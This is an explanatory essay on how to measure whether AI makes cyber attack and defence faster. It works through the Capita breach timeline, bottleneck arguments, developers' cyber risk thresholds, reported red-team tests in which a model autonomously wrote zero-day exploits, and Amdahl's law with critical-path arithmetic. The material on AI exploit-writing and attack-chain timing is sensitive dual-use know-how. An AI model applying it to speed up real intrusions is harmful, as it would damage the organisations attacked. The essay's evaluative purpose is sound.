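# How to Measure Whether AI Speeds Up Cyber Attack and Defence

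## What sets the pace of a cyber operation

A cyber operation is a series of actions that one party takes through computer networks to achieve a goal on someone else's machines, such as copying files, spying or extorting money. The owners of those machines respond with an operation of their own, in which they try to detect the intruders, shut them out and restore the machines. Both sides automated parts of this work long ago. More recently, AI systems have begun to do parts that used to require a skilled person, such as searching unfamiliar code for security flaws. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text and computer code from very large collections of both. They can finish some of these tasks much faster than a skilled person would.

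If AI speeds up some tasks in a cyber operation, the whole operation may still not finish sooner. The effect depends on how much of the operation's time those tasks take, and much of that time may be spent on things AI doesn't affect.

### An intrusion by the clock

Security specialists describe an intrusion as an attack chain, the sequence of stages from studying the target to achieving the goal. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin popularised one version, called the "cyber kill chain". The American non-profit MITRE maintains a more detailed reference called ATT&CK, which it describes as a public knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, based on real-world observations (MITRE, 2026). A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, such as gaining more rights on a machine, and a technique is one way to achieve it.

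The current version of ATT&CK, version 20, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for ordinary company networks, according to MITRE's October *Updates* (2026). Anyone who compares two studies stage by stage should check which version each one used, because the list changes. Half a year earlier, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to its April *Updates* (2026). ATT&CK is only a vocabulary. It contains no durations, and an attacker can skip tactics or return to them.

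The defender's list of stages is shorter. Guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, divides incident handling into Detect, Respond and Recover, and treats preparation as part of broader risk management (NIST, 2025). For timing, it helps to split Respond in two, because finding out what an alert means and cutting the intruder off are different jobs with different delays. That gives four stages: detect, investigate, contain and repair.

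In March 2023 hackers broke into Capita, a British outsourcing company whose services include administering pensions. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later fined the company £14 million. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) sets out the actions of both attacker and defender in a single hour-by-hour timeline.

| Time (2023) | Attacker (ATT&CK tactic) | Defender (stage) |
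|---|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | A malicious file lands on an employee's device and brings in more malware (Initial Access, Execution) | |
| 22 March, 08:00 | | Security software raises a high-priority alert (detect) |
| 22 March, 12:21 | Attacker logs on with a powerful administrator account (Privilege Escalation) | |
| 23 March, 13:06 | Malware extracts passwords from browsers (Credential Access) | Security software identifies this (detect) |
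| 24 March, 18:07 | | Analysts quarantine the first device (contain) |
| 24–28 March | Attacker explores the network and moves between machines (Discovery, Lateral Movement) | On 28 March staff take three more devices offline (contain) |
| 29 March, 09:22 | | Capita starts its major-incident process (investigate) |
| 29–30 March | Attacker copies out nearly a terabyte of data, starting at 17:26 (Exfiltration) | |
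| 31 March, 00:22–06:07 | Attacker deploys ransomware and starts resetting passwords, affecting 59,359 accounts (Impact) | |
| 31 March to mid-June | | Capita restores its systems, 99% of them by 17 May (repair) |

The attack took a little under nine days from first access to the end of the ransomware deployment. The attackers had their administrator account within four and a half hours, and deploying the ransomware took less than six hours. About a week passed between the administrator log-on and the first theft of data, and the attackers spent some of it exploring the network. A defender's logs record when an attacker acted, but not whether the attacker was working, sleeping, waiting for a colleague or lying low in the gaps. The logs of this attack also start at 07:52 on the first day, so the nine days exclude any earlier preparation.

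The defender's delay is easier to explain. Detection took eight minutes and quarantine took 58 hours. Capita's target for such an alert was one hour, which was normal. ICO found that targets at 16 comparable monitoring services ranged from 15 minutes to four hours, with a mean of slightly over one hour. But in every month since November 2022, Capita had met its target for fewer than 30% of these alerts. The monitoring team lacked staff, according to ICO's short statement on the case, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). The malicious process ran long enough to download further malware, although Capita maintains that its software stopped the process at once. Taking the laptop off the network required a person to work through a ticket. ICO concluded that the delay more likely than not led to the theft of the data.

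So the alert came at machine speed and then waited more than two days for somebody to act on it.

### Fast actions and slow ones

Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University starts an argument from this unevenness. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects 18 arguments about who has the advantage in cyber conflict and 48 further propositions about its character, and considers how better AI would affect each. Two of the propositions concern speed: cyber conflict moves at network speed at the tactical level, that of the single action, but much more slowly at the operational and strategic levels, where people string actions into a campaign and decide whether to run it at all.

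Ordinary software already handles the fast actions in a cyber operation, such as scanning a network, downloading malware, changing a permission, moving files and encrypting a disk. Lohn expects AI to speed these up little. A large neural network is slow by digital standards, so putting one in the middle of a file transfer would not help. An expert-level AI might redesign some of the tools to run more efficiently, but physical and mathematical limits would remain. Signals travel no faster than light, circuits take time to charge, and some algorithms are provably optimal. Guessing a random password takes a certain number of tries on average, and how long those take depends on the available computing power.

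Bandwidth is the easiest limit to see in the Capita case. About 973 gigabytes left the network in the transfer that began on 30 March. Spread over a full day, that is an average of roughly 90 megabits per second. A cleverer attacker would have had the same bandwidth.

Several tasks in a cyber operation can take a long time. These include finding a vulnerability (a flaw that lets an outsider do something the designers did not intend), reverse engineering a program (working out what it does from its compiled form), and writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or a patch (code that fixes one). Lohn expects AI to speed up all of these, as well as some reconnaissance. He thinks the overall gain could be substantial where one of them is a bottleneck task, meaning one that holds up the whole operation.

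Lohn points out that installing patches across organisations has historically caused a longer delay than writing them, even though writing looks like the harder task. Administrators hesitate to install an update because it can force restarts, interrupt a service or, if faulty, cause a widespread outage. Lohn therefore sees more room for AI in testing updates than in writing them. AI may well write patches quickly, but measuring only that speed would miss the longer delay in installation.

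### Delay by choice

Attackers often go slowly on purpose, because a burst of activity can trip an alarm that the same activity spread over a week would not. They may also delay a stage to avoid revealing a tool before they need it. A system that could act a hundred times faster would not directly help an attacker during these delays. It might help indirectly, if greater skill let the attacker do more with each visible action, but a speed test would miss that benefit because it is a gain in stealth.

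An intruder also has trouble using a large AI model inside a victim's network, because both ways of doing so attract attention. The model can run on the victim's machines, where it uses memory and computing power, or on a remote server, which requires sending data out of the network and back. Lohn gives the example of a gigabyte of software, which the defender can take time to scan for flaws but the attacker can't scan on the spot or send elsewhere without risking discovery.

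Defenders can also add delays. Lockouts after too many wrong passwords already do this, and an organisation could require human approval before any mass encryption or very large file transfer, though this would reduce productivity somewhat. In its summary of Lohn's study, CSET treats this ability to "impose delays and frictions" as a way defenders could gain more from AI than attackers do. Attackers depend on servers and accounts that nobody can trace to them, and when defenders block these, attackers have to set up new ones. Lohn suggests that this work could become the new bottleneck if everything else got faster.

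Decisions also take time. A government considering a cyber attack has to weigh escalation, diplomacy and the views of several departments, some of which will not say plainly what they want. AI could prepare such a decision faster, but it cannot make the departments agree. Lohn thinks these delays will last as long as people want to stay in control of the agents that act for them, human or machine. He expects the pace at this level to depend more on "brazenness and willingness to delegate" than on technical skill. He adds that fear of a rival who has already delegated may push people to hand over decisions sooner than improvements in AI would.

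Defenders face a smaller version of the same choice every day. Disconnecting or wiping a machine can disrupt the business, and an attacker can cause that disruption by tricking an automated defender into doing either. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation by the National Academies, gives a similar reason why validating alerts, coordinating a response and deploying patches are hard to speed up. These tasks need care and often involve several teams.

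### How much one slow part matters

Lohn argues that the stages of an attack can sometimes run in parallel, but often each needs the result of the one before. Some stages also repeat. For example, an attacker may study the target before getting in and again before building the next tool. He concludes that if any part of a campaign stays slow, the whole campaign stays slow.

Taken literally, that claim is too strong. Suppose an operation needs ten days to write an exploit and then thirty days to get permission to use it. If AI cuts the ten days to one, the operation takes 31 days instead of 40. But no improvement elsewhere can bring the total below thirty days as long as the permission takes thirty days and nobody can start on it earlier.

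It is also an argument rather than a measurement. Lohn worked from the literature and structured brainstorming, timed nothing, and calls his assessments preliminary and uncertain. Although the logic of the floor does not depend on how good AI was in 2025, his list of which parts are slow and will stay slow does, at least in part, so it needs checking against newer systems.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, observes that sophisticated cyber attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. CNAS sees this as one reason cyber attacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. It expects that sufficiently capable AI could remove this bottleneck by running the entire attack chain at machine speed, without people.

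The disagreement is about why cyber operations take months. If most of that time is spent on labour, AI could in principle do the work and shorten a campaign to days or weeks. Lohn accepts that this would matter a great deal, because a state could then prepare a cyber attack to support a ground invasion only days away. If most of the time is spent on caution, stealth and waiting for approval, operations will get faster only if people decide to accept more risk. The mix probably differs between attackers, since a ransomware gang, for example, doesn't have to consult a foreign ministry.

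### Four meanings of "faster"

With all this in view, "AI makes cyber attacks faster" can mean at least four things.

Task speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If an analyst needs ten hours alone to work out what a piece of malware does and two hours with a model's help, the task speedup is five.

End-to-end time is the clock time from the start of an operation until it reaches its goal, including waiting, failed attempts and human decisions. If three days of work are followed by a two-week wait for permission, the end-to-end time is 17 days. The end-to-end speedup is the end-to-end time without AI divided by the end-to-end time with AI.

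Throughput is the number of operations completed in a given period, regardless of how long each one takes. A crew that runs ten of those 17-day operations in parallel completes ten in 17 days, but doesn't finish any of them sooner. For some purposes, higher throughput is as good as speed. For example, an attacker who wants to cause havoc in a region, and doesn't care whether the dam or the police station fails, is more likely to disable at least one of them by a deadline if they attack both.

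Tempo is how often one side completes a cycle of observing, deciding and acting during an engagement. A defender who reviews new alerts and acts on them once an hour completes 24 cycles a day.

AI's effect is hard to measure because these quantities can change separately, and the task is by far the easiest to time. The National Academies report that no widely accepted framework exists for evaluating what AI can do in cyber operations, so there is no standard way to estimate one quantity from another.

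Timing a task alone doesn't show how much speeding it up would affect an attack, as the Capita intrusion illustrates. If a tool had made the attackers ten times faster at deploying ransomware, that stage would have shrunk from five and three-quarter hours to about 35 minutes, but the attack would still have lasted more than eight days. The same tenfold gain in reaching the administrator account would have cut four and a half hours to 27 minutes, assuming generously that the attackers worked on it without a pause, and the total would again have hardly changed. However, that gain could have mattered against a faster defender. A defender who met the one-hour target would have quarantined the first device at 09:00, which is more than three hours before the attackers actually used the administrator account but forty minutes after the faster attackers would have used it. Because Capita actually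 took 58 hours, the faster attackers would have gained almost nothing.

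## Stating the speed claim that is to be tested

The four meanings of "faster" lead to four different claims. Each claim needs its own comparison, and a different result would refute each one. Before running anything, an evaluator has to decide which claim to test.

| Claim | What to measure | What to compare it with | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task takes less time | Task speedup | The same task, done to the same standard by similar people without AI | People with AI take just as long, counting failures and time spent checking the output |
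| A whole operation takes less time | End-to-end speedup | Operations against similar targets without AI, including all the waiting | Tasks get faster but operations end no sooner |
| An attacker runs more operations at once | Throughput | A crew of the same size and budget without AI, over the same period | The crew starts more operations but completes no more |
| The attacker gains on the defender | Relative tempo: the attacker's speed compared with the speed at which the defender detects, decides and responds | Both sides without AI, then both sides with it | The defender speeds up by at least as much as the attacker |

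AI can increase throughput by much more than it speeds up each operation from start to finish. In the earlier example of ten days' exploit writing and a thirty-day wait for permission, suppose the crew has one exploit writer and can wait for permission on several operations at once. Without AI, the crew completes three operations a month, and each takes 40 days. If AI cuts the writing to one day, the crew can complete thirty a month, but each still takes 31 days. Throughput rises tenfold, while the end-to-end speedup is only 40/31, or about 1.3.

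An attacker can also get faster and still lose. Suppose an intruder needs ten hours to reach a company's backups and the defender needs twelve hours to shut the intruder out, so the attack succeeds. If AI cuts the intruder's time to five hours and the defender's to four, the attack is twice as fast but fails because the defender finishes an hour earlier.

For this last comparison, the evaluator must also state which part of the network the defender is protecting. CNAS argues that the strongest AI may become too expensive for defenders to run across everything they own, while attackers can afford to use it on one weak spot. A defender might then respond within minutes on the machines the AI covers and within days on the rest.

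It also helps to state in advance the smallest speedup that would matter. If the claim is that AI shortens ransomware operations by at least a quarter, a result that rules out a reduction that large refutes it. A test of six operations that finds no clear difference probably doesn't refute the claim, because durations vary too much for six operations to rule out such a reduction.

### Whose speed, and compared with what

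OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines how capable a model must be before the company requires extra safeguards. One of its criteria for tracking a danger is that the harm be "net new", meaning that existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce it at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, similarly advises companies to write scenarios that name the attacker, the flaws and techniques used, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. A speed test needs most of these details too.

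The choice of attacker matters because AI helps different attackers in different ways. A novice who could never finish a task alone has no completion time to compare against, so there is no speedup to calculate. A criminal group that makes its money from many similar victims may care mostly about how many it can attack in a given time. A state team may already have its exploits and be waiting for permission to use them, in which case writing exploits faster changes little.

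Attackers also differ in what they can get a model to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests when the company tested it with attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work. The exploit-writing results in the same post come from Daybreak Blue, a restricted form of access meant for defensive work, so they don't show how fast a criminal with an ordinary account would be.

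Even within a single test, the measured time can depend on the exact target. In a test by OpenAI, Astra produced a working exploit for a web browser after 29 hours. Experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that adapting the exploit to the public version took another 12 hours, so the total was 29 hours for the test build and 41 hours for the public version.

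The choice of comparison tools matters at least as much. If a task takes 40 hours with 2021 tools, ten hours with last year's AI model and eight hours with this year's, the speedup is 5 against the 2021 tools and 1.25 against last year's model. The first figure shows whether AI has made the task faster, while the second shows whether releasing the new model would make it faster still for attackers who already have the old one.

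Finally, the evaluator has to decide what people may do during the test. In the browser test, OpenAI's experts could supervise for safety and check results, but they couldn't offer ideas or steer the research. OpenAI notes that people who use AI agents to look for flaws normally steer them, for example away from dead ends. Steering could speed up the work, but it could also slow it down if the agent has to wait overnight for an answer, so a time measured under one arrangement is a poor guide to the time under the other.

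### New abilities and faster work

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of uplift from AI. Capability uplift lets people do something they could not do before. Throughput uplift lets them do more of what they could already do, or do it faster. Because throughput uplift covers both the scale and the speed of attacks, a finding of throughput uplift does not show which of the two has increased.

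In a test with a deadline, throughput uplift can easily look like capability uplift. Suppose ten people have eight hours to break into a test machine. Three succeed without AI and nine succeed with it, so AI seems to have given six people a new ability. But if nine would have succeeded without AI in twenty hours, those six already had the ability and only ran out of time.

The evaluator makes the opposite mistake by timing only the people who finish. Suppose only two of ten people can do a task without AI, and each takes four hours. With AI, those two take two hours each, and the other eight finish in six. AI has halved the time for the first two and made the task possible for the rest, but the average time among finishers rises from 4 hours to 5.2, so AI appears to slow the task down. To avoid both mistakes, the evaluator should let the group without AI keep going well past the deadline,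 record every failure, and report separately on those who could do the task without AI.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model long since surpassed by newer ones, on 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11. They concluded that AI at the time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale and did not enable breakthroughs. The model solved one of the 12 hardest challenges, which is consistent with the claim about breakthroughs. But the number of challenges solved doesn't measure speed, so that claim must rest on other evidence, presumably their analysis of real misuse and attack costs. Their proposed method tests AI on the most costly stages of common attacks and does include completion time as a measure, along with success rate and the ability to repeat a task across many targets.

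### What the developers' thresholds require

OpenAI's framework has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do so by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI says it worries that this would increase the volume of existing attacks and might upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

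This is mainly a throughput claim. The natural test would count how many operations a crew completes in a month with and without the model. Testing the worry about the balance between attack and defence would also require a defender. OpenAI instead assessed High using hacking puzzles and a benchmark called CVE-Bench, and has since retired both because they had become too easy. Puzzle scores can show that a model can automate some of the work, but not that a crew would complete more operations.

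The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold requires "automating", although AI might give human attackers a huge boost well before it automates anything. The threshold could still cover such a boost, since its wording introduces automation with "including by". But the objection identifies a gap in the tests. A model that let each attacker handle five times as many victims would remove a bottleneck to scaling even if it could not finish an operation alone.

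*Strengthening cyber resilience*, a later OpenAI post, explains High differently. It describes a High model as one that can write working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. This is capability uplift, which need not involve scaling, since a model could help a team with a single stealthy intrusion over six months.

The Critical level contains no speed claim. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It can also reach it by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Hardened systems have extra protections against attack. A model that needed a year and ten million dollars for each exploit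 could in principle be Critical, although it would hardly remove a bottleneck to scaling.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't specify a speedup, but its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, in the same document, does. One way for a model to reach that threshold is to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. This criterion specifies a whole process, a baseline year, a ratio and a duration, which is what a testable speed claim needs.

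Google DeepMind's threshold is broader. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold includes no figure for speed or cost, but the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that the company considers in its risk modelling how far a model could reduce the cost of such attacks.

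AI can raise expected harm by letting attackers launch more attacks (throughput uplift) or worse ones (capability uplift). A faster task matters only to the extent that it makes attacks cheaper, more numerous or more damaging. An attack can also take less time but cost more, for example when an attacker pays for many copies of a model to work in parallel. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold, an early warning, but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' copy of the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. That result doesn't distinguish between time saved, money saved and abilities gained.

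Any such threshold also becomes outdated. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that new flaws keep appearing while people patch old ones, which makes it hard to set a lasting definition of an extreme capability.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" its framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. The announcement set no new cyber threshold, and in September OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 conditions. In November it also rated a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* explains that rating in nearly the same words as the zero-day condition.

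### The Astra designation

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The announcement opens with a warning that AI models can enable attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale". On 1 September, the company concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. Its evidence is mostly about whether Astra can do certain things, although a reader could easily take the conclusion as a finding that Astra makes attacks faster.

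The most direct evidence comes from the browser test and a second long test, in which Astra found several unknown flaws in the core of a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, wrote an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Astra had the source code of both targets, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (helper agents working in parallel).

These tests support the claim that Astra can find and exploit zero-days without human guidance, but it is less clear that it can do so in "many" hardened systems. The security company Irregular also tested Astra and reported that it used unknown flaws to attack browsers, phones and cloud databases successfully. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened". Outsiders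 can't check, because OpenAI is withholding the product names and configurations while the flaws may remain unpatched. However, OpenAI regards its results as a lower bound, since longer runs or better tools might achieve more.

The 12, 29 and 41 hours are the closest thing to a speed result, but OpenAI published no human times to compare them with. Rodriguez and colleagues cite earlier research that finding a zero-day can take an expert months. Dividing those months by OpenAI's hours would give an enormous but misleading speedup, because it would compare one expert with a large team of agents, on different targets and probably with different access to source code. If all 64 subagents had worked for the full 29 hours, the browser test would have used 1,856 agent-hours before the adaptation began. To measure task speedup fairly, human experts would need to attack the same builds with the same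 source code and tools. Even then, the result would cover only finding and exploiting a flaw, and not getting into an organisation, moving through its network or the other steps that add to end-to-end time.

OpenAI's benchmarks mostly compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a reverse-engineering test, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks in up to four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. It also used about a quarter as many output tokens, the fragments of text a model produces. Fewer tokens usually mean less computing, but converting them into hours requires knowing how fast the model runs and how long it waits for its tools.

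ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, limits tokens but not clock time. A token limit, like a deadline, can make the two kinds of uplift hard to tell apart. A model that needs fewer tokens finishes more tasks before the limit, including some that a less efficient model might have solved with a larger budget. OpenAI reports that Astra's lead over Sol is clearest for short solutions, so part of the lead may come from token efficiency.

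The other claims have even less evidence. Irregular tested longer attack tasks and reported success rates, with Astra solving nine of ten at least once, but did not report how long whole operations took with and without AI. Irregular also estimates that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. This is relevant to Google's question about cost, and to throughput if money limits an attacker, but it again compares Astra with an older model. None of these results measure whether a defender using AI would have kept up.

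The figures for GPT-6 Cyber sound more like throughput. According to OpenAI's figures in Anzar Mehraj's Reuters report, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. But the report doesn't give how long the work took or how many exploits the same researchers would have written without the model. An exploit is also only one part of an operation, because attackers still have to choose victims, get in and carry out the rest of each attack.

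## Calculating what a faster task does to the whole operation

When the stages of an operation run one after another, a short formula converts the speedup of a task into the speedup of the whole operation. The formula needs separate adjustments for retries, parallel work and crews that run several operations at once.

### Amdahl's law

Call the original end-to-end time T. Suppose one stage takes a share p of that time, and AI makes it faster by a factor s, the task speedup. The stage shrinks from pT to pT/s, while the rest still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old total by the new one, T cancels out and leaves:

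end-to-end speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, argued against the idea that the future belonged to computers with many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were "data management housekeeping", which seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought a specialised design might halve the housekeeping but was unlikely to cut it to a third, so parallel processing could make a computer at most five to seven times faster. His paper has no equations, and the formula now called Amdahl's law came later.

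Take an invented operation that lasts 100 clock hours:

| Stage | Hours without AI | Hours with exploit development ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 10 | 10 |
| Exploit development | 40 | 4 |
| Gaining access | 5 | 5 |
| Movement through the network | 15 | 15 |
| Infrastructure (setting up servers and accounts to attack from) | 10 | 10 |
| Human decisions | 20 | 20 |
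| Total | 100 | 64 |

Here p is 0.4 and s is 10, so the end-to-end speedup is 100/64, or 1.56. The other 60 hours would remain even if the exploit took no time, so speeding up this stage alone can't take the speedup past 1.67. Making the stage a hundred times faster instead of ten saves only another 3.6 hours. The crew would save slightly more by cutting the time it spends on decisions from 20 hours to 16.

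Before running any tests, an evaluator can also use the formula to work out how much faster a task must get to support a claim about the whole operation. If the claim is that AI shortens such an operation by at least a quarter, the total has to fall to 75 hours or less. Exploit development would then have to drop from 40 hours to 15, a speedup of about 2.7 times. If the claim is that AI halves the operation's length, no speedup in exploit development alone can support it, because the other tasks still take 60 of the original 100 hours.

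When AI speeds up several stages, the evaluator divides each stage's hours by that stage's speedup and adds the results. If everything except human decisions became ten times faster, the operation would take 8 + 20 = 28 hours, a speedup of 3.6. However fast the other stages became, the 20 hours of human decisions would limit the overall speedup to 5.

It is easy to get p wrong because it is a share of the original clock time, including the hours when nobody is doing anything. An evaluator who left out the human decisions because they aren't technical work would wrongly count exploit development as 40 hours of 80 and get a speedup of 1.82. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar temptation for chip designers. The software company Synopsys reported that AI made one selected design workflow up to 50 times faster, but Wang warns that such figures do not measure an equivalent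 cut in the time to deliver a chip.

### When attempts fail

The task takes the 4 hours shown in the table only if the AI always succeeds. Suppose instead that each 4-hour attempt has a 50% chance of success, regardless of how earlier attempts went.

Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds and N the average number of attempts an exploit needs. Every exploit needs at least one attempt, and with probability 1 − q that attempt fails and the crew has to start again, so N = 1 + (1 − q)N, which gives N = 1/q. If q is one half, the crew needs two attempts on average, or 8 hours. The operation then averages 68 hours, and the end-to-end speedup falls to 1.47. For a fair comparison, the 4 hours per attempt must include the time it takes to notice a failure, and the 40 hours without AI must include human failures.

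A crew could spend more on computing to run two attempts at the same time. At least one would succeed three times in four, so the stage would take an average of 5.3 hours instead of 8.

Assuming that repeated attempts are independent can overstate how much retrying helps. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) looks at published results for coding agents, AI systems that write and repair software on their own. One agent, Verdent, solved 76.1% of its tasks in a single attempt and 81.2% within three, whereas independent attempts would have brought it to 98.6%. Verdent made its attempts one after another in the same context, with its earlier work still in front of it, and the paper attributes the shortfall to earlier errors contaminating later attempts. Another agent, USEagent, also fell short when it started each attempt afresh, rising from 33.2% to 49.5% over five attempts when independence would have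 predicted 87%. The likely reason is that tasks differ in difficulty, and an agent that fails a hard one will probably fail it again.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found the same pattern in chains of 20 coding requests. The models completed between 38% and 67% of the chains on the first attempt and between 60% and 84% within eight attempts. If all chains were equally hard, even a model with a 38% success rate would have completed about 98% within eight. Every model failed the same 19 chains on every attempt. The chains are programming tasks rather than attacks, but attack targets presumably differ in difficulty too.

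This can matter more than the success rate. If the AI's first attempt succeeds on half of all targets and no attempt ever succeeds on the other half, testing the AI once per target will still measure a 50% success rate. Suppose the crew hands the job to a person after three failures, and that person needs the full 40 hours. Half the exploits then take 4 hours and half take 52, for an average of 28. The whole operation averages 88 hours, a speedup of only 1.14. If the attempts were independent, the same three-failure limit would give an average of 12 hours for the exploit and a speedup of 1.39.

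To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to try each target several times and record which attempt succeeded. If only single attempts are available, *UpSkill* (2026) offers a correction it calls "crude". It counts k attempts whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ as about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent attempts, so three attempts with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5. Someone still has to guess the correlation.

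### When work runs in parallel

Amdahl's law treats the operation as stages that run one after another, but some stages can overlap. For example, the crew might set up its servers while somebody writes the exploit. The end-to-end time then depends on the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that takes the longest.

Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, developed the method for construction projects at the chemical company duPont. The planner lists each task and the tasks that must finish before it can begin. A task's earliest start is when the last of those earlier tasks finishes, and adding the task's duration gives its earliest finish. Working through the list from beginning to end gives the shortest possible time for the whole project. Waiting for a delivery or for funding approval also counts as a task.

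Suppose the crew in the invented operation can start both exploit development and infrastructure once reconnaissance ends at hour 10, and must finish both before it can gain access. The remaining stages follow in order.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance ends | hour 10 | hour 10 |
| Exploit is ready | hour 50 | hour 14 |
| Infrastructure is ready | hour 20 | hour 20 |
| Crew can start gaining access | hour 50 | hour 20 |
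| Operation ends, after 40 more hours | hour 90 | hour 60 |

The end-to-end speedup is 90/60, or 1.5. An evaluator who overlooked the infrastructure because it used to be ready 30 hours early would expect the operation to end at hour 54 and would report a speedup of 1.67. Making exploit development four times faster would have produced the same 1.5 speedup, since the exploit would then have been ready at hour 20, along with the servers. Speeding it up further doesn't shorten the operation, because the exploit can't be run until the servers are ready.

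The speedup depends on the order of the work. If the crew could start on the infrastructure at hour 0, the servers would be ready by hour 10, the operation would end at hour 54, and the speedup really would be 1.67.

People are not very good at guessing which tasks lie on the critical path, even in their own projects. Kelley and Walker tried their method on a $10 million chemical plant and found that only about 10% of the jobs were critical. Of 156 deliveries of equipment and designs, seven were critical, and the company's ordinary schedulers had missed three of them. An outsider guessing how a criminal crew organises its work will probably do worse.

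The size of the crew also matters, because two tasks can run in parallel only if there is someone to do each one. Another duPont schedule called for 27 mechanics when the company had eight, and allowing for this lengthened the critical path by about 20%. AI might ease this constraint for an attacker. If one person has to write the exploit and then set up the servers, the operation takes 100 hours without AI. If AI writes the exploit while that person sets up the servers, it takes 60. That is a speedup of 1.67, which Amdahl's law would allow only if AI wrote the exploit instantly.

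Retries can delay an operation even when the retried task is, on average, shorter than the one running in parallel. If each attempt at the exploit has an independent 50% chance of success, the exploit takes 8 hours on average, compared with 10 hours for infrastructure. But one time in four the first two attempts both fail, so the exploit takes at least 12 hours and the crew has to wait for it. On average, it takes 11.5 hours until both are ready, and the operation lasts 61.5 hours instead of 60.

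The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal projects, calls this effect merge bias. Its *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives an example in which two tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, and the next step needs both. That step has only a 36% chance of starting on time, or 22% if it needs a third such test. An attack plan with many branches will therefore tend to finish later than an estimate based on the average length of each branch.

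### Running more operations at once

None of these calculations apply to throughput. Suppose the crew now has ten AI agents, gives each one its own operation, and runs the stages of each operation in sequence again. If nobody has to wait, each operation takes 64 hours, and the crew finishes ten operations every 64 hours.

But each operation also needs 20 hours of human decisions. If one operator makes all of them and they take the operator's full attention, the crew can't complete more than one operation every 20 hours, or 3.2 every 64. The fourth agent adds very little and the remaining six add nothing. Throughput is still five times that of the original crew, which completed one operation every 100 hours.

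Each operation, however, now takes twice as long as it did without AI. With ten always under way and one finishing every 20 hours, an operation takes 200 hours from start to finish, including 136 hours waiting for the operator. The crew still completes five times as many operations as it did without AI.

*Constraint Migration* (Phetmanee, 2026) proves the general version of this limit for a simple model of a pipeline, in which throughput equals the capacity of the slowest stage. Speeding up any other stage doesn't raise throughput, and if two stages tie for slowest, both have to improve. If people must carry out some stages without help, throughput can never exceed the capacity of the slowest of those, however fast the machines are. The model has no queues, randomness or rework, and Phetmanee has not tested it on data, so its result is best read as an upper limit on throughput. The model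 would give the right throughput for the crew with ten agents but would not predict the 200 hours.

The ceiling depends on what the 20 hours consist of. If each operation takes two hours of the operator's attention and 18 hours of waiting for a superior to reply, many operations can wait at the same time. One operator could then handle an operation every two hours, and ten agents could get close to their ten operations per 64 hours. A study needs to log attention and waiting separately, because a single total of 20 hours for human decisions doesn't show how much of that time was waiting.

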